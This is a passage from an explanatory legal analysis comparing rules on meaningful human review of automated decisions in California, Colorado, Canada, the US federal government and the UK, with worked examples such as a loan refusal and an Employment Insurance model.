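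The agency also denied that businesses could certify themselves out of the rules, because a business that uses ADMT without complying breaks the law. But each business makes the first judgement about whether its own reviewers are sufficient for the exemption, and these rules do not require it to tell anyone if it decides they are. Applicants then receive no ADMT notice and may never learn that they received a score they could complain about. The EU at least requires providers to document and register their claims to exemption.

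Some businesses asked the agency to accept a reviewer equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without reviewing every result. The agency refused, so a business that checks only a sample of decisions would probably fail the test for the decisions it did not check. The agency did confirm that reviewers need not examine "all" the information in a case.

### Opting out or appealing

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must normally let people opt out and have the decision made another way. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The regulations also exempt some admission, hiring and work-allocation decisions from the opt-out requirement. The agency removed a proposed exception for security, fraud prevention and safety.

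The human appeal is a remedy that also works as a partial exemption. A tool falls outside the ADMT rules entirely if a qualified reviewer is involved before the decision. If the reviewer is involved only on appeal, the business is excused from offering an opt-out but must still provide notice and access. The business chooses whether to offer applicants an opt-out, which lets them avoid the software, or an appeal, in which they must persuade a reviewer to change the result after being refused.

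The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* completed the rulemaking in September 2025. Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The CCPA allows fines of roughly $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if it is intentional, so the total can be large for a company that makes thousands of decisions.

### Medical necessity: a decision reserved for clinicians

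Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software used by health plans and health insurers may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

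The insurer can still use AI to help with the review, for example to find the relevant scans and test results in a long record. The tool must consider the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on data about a group. A program would break this rule if it recommended ending a patient's rehabilitation after 17 days solely because most patients have left by then.

SB 1120 requires a human in the loop, so an insurer that leaves refusals to software breaks the law even if no patient complains. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. Older Californian law also gives patients a remedy, an independent medical review of the refusal. SB 1120 specifies the qualifications of the insurer's reviewer and the material to consider more exactly than the privacy regulations do, but it does not limit how many cases a doctor may decide in an hour. An insurer could meet the licensing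 requirement with a doctor who has little time to disagree, although a doctor who signed refusals without reading them would not meet the requirement to consider the patient's circumstances.

### Colorado replaces its 2024 Act

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205 of 2024, required developers and deployers of systems that the state called high-risk to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Deployers would also have had to run risk management programmes and assess their systems' impact. People who received an adverse decision could appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

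The legislature postponed that Act and then replaced it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026, both chambers passed it by large majorities, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The new Act drops the duty of care and relies on documentation, notices and rights for individuals. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

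The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits. It defines ADMT more broadly than California does, including tools that only "guide, or assist" a decision. The main limit is that the output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The law has no revenue threshold and also applies to nonprofit organisations.

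Except in employment decisions, most of the Act does not apply to organisations subject to federal health privacy law, including health insurers. A Colorado patient whose health insurer refuses to cover treatment therefore cannot use the Act to obtain a human review, whereas California requires a clinician to make such decisions.

### What counts as meaningful human review

The Colorado Act defines "meaningful human review" by the reviewer's powers, training, knowledge and conduct. An example would be the review of a letting company's decision to turn down a tenant because its software predicted missed rent.

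The deployer must designate an individual with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. An employee who can only forward the tenant's complaint to the manager who refused the application does not qualify. The reviewer must also be trained to conduct the review, but the Act does not specify the content or length of the training.

The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". For the tenant, this could mean bank statements and a previous landlord's letter, rather than the software's summary of them. From this evidence, the reviewer can discover that the software attributed someone else's unpaid rent to the tenant, an error the score alone would not reveal.

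The reviewer may not "default to the system output". This addresses automation bias more directly than the EU's AI Act, which only aims to make overseers aware of it. But an outsider can rarely tell whether a reviewer defaulted to the score or considered the evidence and agreed. A record of the reviewer's reasons and figures on how often reviews change the result would help. Colorado's Act requires deployers to keep, for three years, records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, but it does not specifically mention either of these.

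The reviewer needs access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. Deployers will often depend on the developer for this information, so developers must supply instructions for using and monitoring the system and, where applicable, for meaningful human review, along with the system's known limitations. They can withhold source code, model weights and other trade secrets.

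These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the tool for such decisions. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, advises developers to explain, as appropriate, how to determine the main factors behind a particular output. A company that builds its product on another developer's ADMT would have to pass that developer's documentation on to its customers. Unlike the EU, Colorado does not require developers to provide a way to override or stop the system.

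### Review on request, if commercially reasonable

Colorado does not require deployers to provide this review before they make a decision, so they can leave every refusal to software if nobody asks for review afterwards. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has thirty days to explain the decision in plain language, including the technology's role, and to tell the person about their rights. The person may then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data, and for meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

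The Act does not define commercial reasonableness. A company that makes thousands of $200 loans could argue that an hour of a trained employee's time costs more than the loan would earn. That argument is strongest for low-value, high-volume decisions, which deployers are also most likely to automate fully. The 2024 Act's condition, technical feasibility, would have been harder to use this way, since a person can nearly always read a file.

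The attorney general's August draft narrowed the gap. It listed factors for judging commercial reasonableness. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* explains that the draft also presumed review is required for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the reviewer would, where feasible, have to be independent of the original decision-maker and not that person's subordinate. The reviewer also could not use ADMT for the review, which would stop a company from having a second model check the first and an employee sign the result.

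The US Chamber of Commerce objects that the October version of this rule still goes too far. Its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), argues that the statute requires only a trained individual with authority to override. This reading omits much of the statute's definition, including primary evidence and the ban on defaulting to the output. The Chamber's objection on independence is stronger because the statute does not mention it.

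### The same loan refusal in both states

A self-employed baker applies in her own name for a loan to buy an oven. The lender's software scores her sales records and recommends refusal, and a loan officer refuses the loan. The loan's purpose matters because the CCPA exempts information that federal financial privacy law covers. That law covers most applications for household loans but does not protect people who borrow for a business. Colorado has no equivalent exemption, and its rules cover various kinds of data that California's do not, as the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) points out.

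| | California: human involvement | Colorado: meaningful human review |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the refusal | After the refusal, if the baker asks |
| Authority | To make or change the decision | To approve, modify or override it |
| Knowledge | How to interpret and use the score | Training, plus information on the score's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors |
| Evidence | The score and other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence |
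| Agreement with the score | No express rule | The reviewer may not default to it |
| Legal effect | The ADMT rules do not apply | The lender meets the baker's request |

Suppose first that the officer refuses the loan without opening the sales records. Under California's rules, this doesn't count as human involvement, so the lender should have notified the baker in advance and offered an opt-out or a human appeal. Under Colorado's Act, the score materially influenced the refusal, so the lender must explain the score's role. If the baker asks, the lender must also have a trained person examine the records, provided this is commercially reasonable. The lender can combine the explanation with the notice that federal credit law already requires, as long as the notice also covers the tool and her rights under the Act.

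Now suppose that the officer spends half an hour on the records and agrees with the score. This more careful review makes a mistake less likely, but it also takes the tool outside California's ADMT rules. If the officer mistook a normal summer dip in sales for a failing business, the baker has no right of appeal under those rules.

The result in Colorado depends on how the attorney general defines material influence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards in August. Both presume material influence if the decision-maker saw a score about the applicant and the outcome matches it, but the deployer can rebut the presumption. Under the first, the score would be a minor factor only if its effect was trivial. A judgement that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the score would be good evidence of this. Under the second, the score could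 be a minor factor if other information played a significantly larger role. The deployer could show that the decision-maker had independently analysed substantial evidence, understood the subject and had authority to decide.

The October draft adopts the second standard, which Crenshaw welcomes. Human involvement can therefore work as an exemption in Colorado too. If the lender proves that the sales records outweighed the score, the baker loses her right to a review, much as she would in California. The standard also lets the officer see the score first, although knowing that the software recommends refusal may change how the officer reads the records.

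Crenshaw still opposes the presumption because it applies even when a reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool for independent reasons. But the lender can rebut the presumption with its own records, while the baker cannot prove what influenced the officer. Without the presumption, lenders would have less reason to document their reviews.

### Enforcement and the challenges to Colorado's law

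Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the Act's disclosure and review duties, so a person cannot sue under the Act when a company ignores their request for review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give the company sixty days to correct a violation before enforcing these duties, if correction is possible and the company did not act knowingly or repeatedly. Developers and deployers can also be liable under existing discrimination law, each in proportion to its fault.

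The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The office published a first draft on 11 August and an interim draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained at the hearing about the short time for implementation. AFSA (2026), a lenders' association, had warned in September that businesses might have two months or less between the final rules and the deadline, which it considered too little time to find and train reviewers and give them access to primary evidence. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

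The interim draft keeps the January date. In the accompanying letter, the attorney general's office promises to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and wants companies to have at least twelve months after publication to comply, or staged deadlines.

Litigation adds some uncertainty. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, the AI developer xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 Act, and enforcement was suspended. A suspension would matter most between 30 June 2026, when the 2024 Act's duties were due to start, and 1 January 2027, when its replacement takes effect. It is less clear that the suspension could extend to the new Act, which no longer contains the duty of care. The attorney general plans enforcement from January, which suggests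 that the office does not think it could.

The federal government has also opposed state AI laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funding. He also criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in the order. The order cannot itself override a state law, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected both states' rules to apply from 1 January.

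## Canada and the US federal government: rules for the state's own use of AI

The Canadian and US federal governments have also given their departments and agencies internal rules for using AI, and both sets of rules require human oversight. Canada scores each system, and a person must make the final decision when the score is above a certain level. The US government has no such scale, and each agency decides how much oversight suits the uses it classes as high-impact.

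### Who must follow Canada's Directive

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the Canadian civil service, launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It amended the Directive on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent and senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The Directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It covers systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones they have significantly changed since. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also lists who is exempt. The largest exemption affecting benefits is for the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the national child benefit and collects taxes. The armed forces and national security systems are also exempt, although the government encourages departments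 to apply as much of the Directive to security systems as they safely can.

Within those 97 institutions, the Directive applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers even software that summarises a file for the officer who decides. A department therefore remains covered if it adds a human reviewer, which can exempt a business in California, or shows that the output had little influence, which can exempt a deployer in Colorado. Software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, is exempt because it does not replace any judgement.

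### How a score becomes a level

A department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts to design a system and again before launch, and must publish the second version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. Questions about data carry up to 55 points and those about the decision's impact up to 52. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

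Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of these points, it deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. The final score, as a percentage, places the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Impact | Score | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
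| I | Little or none | 0–25% | The system may | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | The system may | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | High | 51–75% | A person must | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | A person must | Treasury Board |

The last two columns follow the consultation draft of the 2025 amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted text numbers some sections differently, so its wording may differ too. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already separated Levels II and III by requiring a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

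Under the draft, staff at Levels I and II take part in quality assurance and can override the system's decisions, but nobody has to look at a case before the decision takes effect. At Levels III and IV, the department must clearly define what people do during the process, and they must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. Staff at these levels must repeat their training, which must cover how the technology works. Like the EU's AI Act, the draft sets no minimum time for each case. It does not mention automation bias, but it would require departments to record every human override and use the records to find and correct problems. Those records would also show if a reviewer never overrides the system.

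A person can make the final decision without deciding every part of it. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that the immigration department's tool for visitor visas automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications. An officer then assesses whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision, which can still be a refusal. If software made negative findings in the same way, an officer who simply accepted them would still formally make the final decision. The draft's requirement to review the output for accuracy would then matter more than the rule about who makes that decision.

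One weakness of the scoring is that serious consequences for people are not enough to require a human decision, because the level depends on the total score. A system with the maximum score for impact and for type of decision, but no other points, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is only Level II. This is an extreme case, since a system with such effects would normally use personal data and score points elsewhere. But it would still need about 25 more points from other questions before a person had to make the decision.

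The deduction for safeguards can also move a system from Level III to Level II, where the department may let it decide alone. A raw score of 95 points is 56 per cent, or Level III. Strong safeguards reduce it to about 81 points, or 48 per cent. If the department later adds safeguards to meet the requirements of the system's level, that level does not fall unless the department completes a new assessment.

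Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring answer if they do not know the correct one. A department that knows little about a system it bought could therefore get a lower score than one that investigated the same system and found problems. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns more generally that errors in such scores, or misreadings of them, can themselves create risks.

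### An Employment Insurance example

Employment Insurance pays benefits to Canadians who have lost their jobs. When an employer corrects a record of someone's work, the department has to recalculate the claim, which may raise, lower or not change the benefit. It faces about 300,000 of these recalculations a year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

Employment and Social Development Canada trained a model on past claims to predict the outcome of recalculating old claims that have ended or gone dormant. The department can then close the recalculations for which the model predicts no change and send officers the ones most likely to matter. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the department scored the model on an earlier version of the questionnaire.

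| Department's answers | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, the service would be late or inefficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system supports an officer (partial automation) | 2 |
| The effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| Little or no impact on rights, dignity and privacy, health, income or the environment | 5 |
| The system uses personal information in decisions about the same people | 6 |
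| It combines several data sources and connects to other IT systems | 8 |
| Security class of the data, and who controls and collected it | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The department earned 29 points for safeguards, too few for the deduction, so the final score stayed at 30. This put the model in Level I, which requires no direct human involvement in decisions. On today's scale, 30 points would be 18 per cent, also Level I. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire has grown since; an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions.

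Eighteen of the 30 points came from the data and only nine from the questions on automation and impact. The department said it expected little effect on people's income because the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90 per cent of the time. It said the worst case would be the model classifying someone who is owed a higher benefit as "no change". The 90 per cent figure does not show how often this happens, because the errors could be mostly unchanged claims sent to officers unnecessarily, which would only take up officers' time, or mostly underpaid people whose files the model closes.

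Officers check a random sample of the claims for which the model predicts no change, and they recalculate the benefit if the person asks about the file. The department could use the sample to estimate how often the model misses underpayments. Recalculation on request helps only people who suspect that the department owes them money, and someone whose benefit stayed the same has little reason to ask.

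Some of the department's answers are hard to reconcile. It said that the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, but also that the system could not give reasons for its recommendations. It said that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four risk points, and later that it works in a closed system with no such connections, which earned a point for safeguards. It pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six answers, including its explanations of why the effects on rights and on dignity and privacy would be small. None of this would have moved the model to a level that requires a human decision, but similar answers could put a system near the threshold at the wrong level.

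According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the current form also requires a department to estimate the harm to people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, and to explain its answer. For this model, those are the people whose underpayment nobody would notice.

### What is known about compliance

The published assessments are the main public evidence of whether departments follow the Directive. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that nearly half of those published by August 2024 came from the immigration department. That department may automate more than others, or it may just be better at publishing its assessments. Kaye also found that IT staff often completed the early assessments, although many of the questions concern law and the effects on clients.

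The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) listed the excluded organisations and the monitoring of implementation among the problems to address. The government's draft amendments would require a senior official in each department to approve a summary of how a system meets the Directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would monitor implementation and publish an annual summary.

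For systems at Level II or above, the department must also have outside experts review the system, and must publish the review or a summary before launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. These experts could catch contradictory answers like those in the Employment Insurance assessment, but that model was Level I, so it needed no review.

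The government has since published a first version of a register of its AI systems, compiled partly from the assessments and partly from answers to parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. The register also includes AI that plays no part in decisions about people, which the assessments do not cover. Neither the register nor the assessments can show whether an officer at Level III actually weighs each case. The override records would be better evidence, because an assessment describes a department's plans before launch.

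If a department ignored the Directive, the 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to take any measure it considered appropriate under the law on government finances. Departments do not face fines like those in the EU. The Directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision, but the challenge follows the rules for the benefit or permit concerned.

The Directive does not cover private companies, even if they use the same software as a department. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a bill the government introduced in 2022, would have regulated high-impact systems in the private sector. It lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended before either chamber had passed it, so Parliament would need a new bill to revive it.

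### When a US federal use is high-impact

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, sets the rules for their use of AI. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster and to follow minimum practices for uses with significant effects. The memorandum replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration had issued in March 2024.

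M-24-10 required agencies to identify decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight, and to train operators to resist automation bias. It also gave people a way to opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human, where practicable. M-25-21 drops all of this, except that people should be able to opt out of pilots when possible.

M-25-21 applies to agencies throughout the executive branch, including independent regulators. It excludes AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. South Korean law also uses the term "high-impact", but its category covers private suppliers and depends partly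 on whether a person makes the decision.

Vought says a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot avoid the minimum practices just by having an employee sign the result. Under a footnote, however, AI can contribute to a decision in a sensitive area without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The two statements are compatible, but they leave agencies considerable room for judgement.

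Suppose software predicts whether a veteran's disability has improved, and a caseworker decides whether to end the payments. If the caseworker nearly always follows the prediction, the prediction is a principal basis for the decision, even though a person makes the decision. If the caseworker relies on a new medical examination and uses the prediction only to decide which files to open first, the prediction probably isn't a principal basis. If the caseworker gives the prediction and the examination similar weight, the wording "a principal basis", rather than "the principal basis", suggests that this use is still high-impact, because a decision can have more than one.

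Human involvement can therefore still exempt a use of AI if it reduces the weight of the output, much as it can under Colorado's test of material influence. In the US federal government, however, the agency that wants to use the system makes this judgement. An official who decides that a use in one of 15 listed categories is not high-impact must document the reasons and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision. The agency must also publish a summary. Continued eligibility for benefits is one of the categories, so the veterans' agency would have to explain in writing why the prediction was not a principal basis for the decision.

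Agencies may be able to avoid this documentation because, in the list, Vought presumes a use to be high-impact only where the AI already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency could argue that the presumption never applied to its caseworkers' tool, so it had nothing to document. That argument conflicts with the instruction to document any departure for uses "in these categories", which would have little purpose if agencies could first decide, without a record, that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision.

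### What US agencies must provide

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses, and three of them directly concern human oversight. Agencies must train operators sufficiently and periodically to interpret and act on the output, and the training must be specific to the system and how the agency uses it. They must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". When "appropriate", they must also give people harmed by an AI-assisted decision a prompt human review and a chance to appeal.

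Vought does not define "suitable" oversight or say when a review is inappropriate. Two agencies could therefore handle the veterans' payments differently and both call their oversight suitable. One might require a caseworker to examine every file before payments stop. The other might let the software stop payments, check a sample each month and offer a review afterwards. The remedy is easier to provide because an agency can adapt an existing appeals process.

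The remaining practices are testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, and feedback from users and the public. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system must examine the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The assessment must cover the system's purpose, data, costs and effects. Vought does not list human oversight arrangements among its contents, whereas the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment must describe them. An American reviewer could therefore approve an assessment that does not explain who can override the system.

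When practicable and consistent with existing agency practices, the AI must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. A footnote covers systems in which waiting for a person would be dangerous, and gives the example of a safety mechanism for which requiring human approval would be impracticable because it must act immediately and automatically to prevent harm.

Software in a federal laboratory might, for instance, detect a gas leak and shut the supply valves. If a technician had to approve each shutdown, the gas could ignite before anyone responded. The agency must still decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate. It could test the detector regularly, have staff investigate every shutdown and let only a trained person reopen the valves. People would then control the system before and after it acts, but not while it acts. Canada's Directive does not have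 to address this problem because it covers decisions about clients, not the physical operation of equipment.

### Waivers, pilots and shutdowns

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices, including human oversight, for a particular system. The officer must first assess that system and its context, and find in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground would justify waiving a requirement for human approval of the gas valves. The second is broader, and an agency with a large backlog of claims might argue that human review would prevent it from paying people on time.

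The chief AI officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, or state that it has no waivers. The public can therefore learn of a waiver, but it is harder to detect an agency that never sought one because it had classed its oversight as suitable.

US pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in and out with enough notice to make an informed choice. Vought's memo sets no maximum length or number of participants. In Canada, by contrast, the Directive applies in full if a trial's output contributes to decisions about real clients. This makes sense for the clients,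 since a wrongly refused benefit harms them just as much in a trial.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had implemented the minimum practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. But the agency is usually the first to judge whether it complies, and OMB, which supervises it, is part of the same executive branch. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a veteran whose payments stop without the promised review would need to rely on other law, such as the appeal rules for veterans' benefits.

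### A fixed scale or a general standard?

The two approaches can lead to the same result. If a US agency used a model like the Canadian one for Employment Insurance, the prediction of "no change" would be a principal basis for closing a file. The use would probably be high-impact, since a wrong prediction could cost someone money. The agency would then have to provide training, suitable oversight and, when appropriate, a human review. It might decide that random checks and a recalculation on request were suitable, which is what the Canadian department provides at Level I.

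They differ when the stakes are higher. If software that ends disability benefits is rated Level III in Canada, an official has to make each final decision, even if there is a backlog. A US agency could let the software end the payments and offer a review afterwards, if it considered this suitable. The Canadian rule is easier to check, because an auditor only has to confirm the system's level and who made the decision. The US standard adapts better to unusual systems such as the gas valves, but it gives auditors no fixed minimum against which to judge an agency's oversight.

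However, the Canadian rule is only as reliable as the score. A department may let benefits software that scores 49 per cent refuse people without a human decision, but an official must decide every case if the software scores 51 per cent. The difference is about three points out of 169, and the Employment Insurance model received more than that for connecting to other IT systems.

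## The United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement in data protection law

The United Kingdom has no general AI law, and its main cross-sector rules on human oversight are in data protection law. These rules bind companies as well as public bodies, unlike the Canadian and US rules for government, but they apply only to decisions about people. When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR as domestic law (the UK GDPR), including the Article 22 limits on solely automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D.

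The new articles have applied in full since 5 February 2026. They are not retroactive, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the old Article 22 still governs a loan that a computer refused in January 2026. An organisation in the EU can leave a significant decision to a computer only under one of three exceptions, whereas an organisation in the UK usually needs no exception if it gives the person certain safeguards.

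### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under Article 22A, a solely automated decision is one made without "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful", so organisations depend on the data protection regulator to explain it. The regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission took over with the same powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

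The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. One chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out its tests for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). Under the first test, a person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while the result can still change. Typing in the data does not count. Neither does designing the system, because the designers finish long before anyone's case arises.

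The reviewer should also have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The reviewer should consider the data and factors behind the decision, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. This applies to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

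The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The draft uses "must" for timing and "should" for authority, training and records. A company with poorly trained reviewers could therefore argue that their involvement was still meaningful, though it would have to persuade the regulator.

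The ICO expects the review to have an "actual impact on the outcome", but the chapter does not require reviewers to change any particular share of decisions. As in Colorado, a record of reviewers' reasons would help distinguish real agreement with the software from automatic approval.

A person can also be meaningfully involved in some cases and not in others. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment tools, applies the test to each case separately. On that approach, if a lender's staff study the files of high-scoring applicants but refuse low scorers at a glance, those refusals are solely automated, even though an employee issued them.

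### Profiling and the ICO's examples

When an organisation judges whether human involvement is meaningful, Article 22A(2) requires it to consider how far it reached the decision by profiling. Profiling includes automatic predictions about someone's health, reliability or finances. The Act does not specify how much weight profiling should carry. The ICO is cautious about profiling because profiles are often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the result.

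One of the ICO's examples is a clocking-in system that flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times. A human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement. This is an easy case because the manager can compare the recorded times with the rota or ask the employee why they were late. If the system instead used dozens of data points to score each employee's future reliability, the same manager, with the same authority, would find it much harder to tell whether a score was wrong. The company would then need better evidence that the manager had really reviewed the score.

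In another example, a retail bank profiles customers' spending and repayments, and an algorithm decides in real time whether to offer each of them a higher credit limit. A person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO finds no meaningful human involvement, because the bank bases the decision entirely on profiling and the system carries it out automatically. It reaches the same conclusion about a factory where an algorithm predicts workers' productivity and sets their pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the result.

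The rules apply only if the system makes a decision and the decision is significant, meaning it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The ICO does not count merely applying a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, as a decision. A lettings platform that assesses someone's rental history, payments and behaviour before blocking a lease does make a decision. Freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can be significant. If similar decisions affect some people seriously and others hardly at all, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart.

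The EU's SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit agency's score as a decision in itself, does not bind UK courts. According to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), responsibility in the UK lies with the organisation that uses a tool's output to make a decision about someone, regardless of who built the tool. A lender that follows an agency's score without real review is therefore making solely automated decisions. It is less clear whether the agency is also making them.

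### Which automated decisions are still restricted

Under EU law, the bank in the credit-limit example would need one of the three exceptions. A UK bank can choose among more legal grounds. The ICO's overview of the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), covers consent, contract, public task and legitimate interests. The legitimate interests ground allows a company to rely on its own commercial interests unless the customer's interests and rights outweigh them.

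One of the two restrictions in Article 22B bars organisations from basing solely automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using personal data for purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, such as preventing crime. Organisations that use this ground do not have to weigh the effect on the individual, which may be why Parliament did not also let them leave the decision to a computer alone.

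The other restriction is on special category data, which includes data about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A significant decision based even partly on such data may be solely automated in only two situations. In the first, the decision is based entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to have processed. In the second, the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest. The law therefore keeps its old approach, a prohibition with exceptions, for this data.

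The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency, using their symptoms and medical history. Without meaningful human involvement, this is automated decision-making based on health data, which the law restricts. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so the hospital would need a legal basis for the triage and a substantial public interest. It could avoid the restriction by having a nurse assess each patient and set the priority, provided the nurse did more than confirm the software's category.

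The restriction can also apply to a company that never asked for sensitive data. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* includes small amounts of such data and data that a system has inferred. Another ICO example is a car insurer that analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe" and sets the premium accordingly. If the software inferred from the posts that a driver was depressed, the insurer would be using health data and would have to meet the stricter conditions.

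### Involvement before the decision, intervention after it

Article 22C requires four safeguards for solely automated significant decisions. The organisation must give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns organisations not to confuse human intervention with human involvement, as the two have different legal effects.

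| | Human involvement | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the decision takes effect | After the decision |
| Which cases | Every case | Cases in which the person asks |
| Legal use | Exemption from Articles 22B and 22C | Remedy under Article 22C |
| If it is missing | The decision is solely automated, so the restrictions and safeguards apply | The organisation breaches Article 22C |

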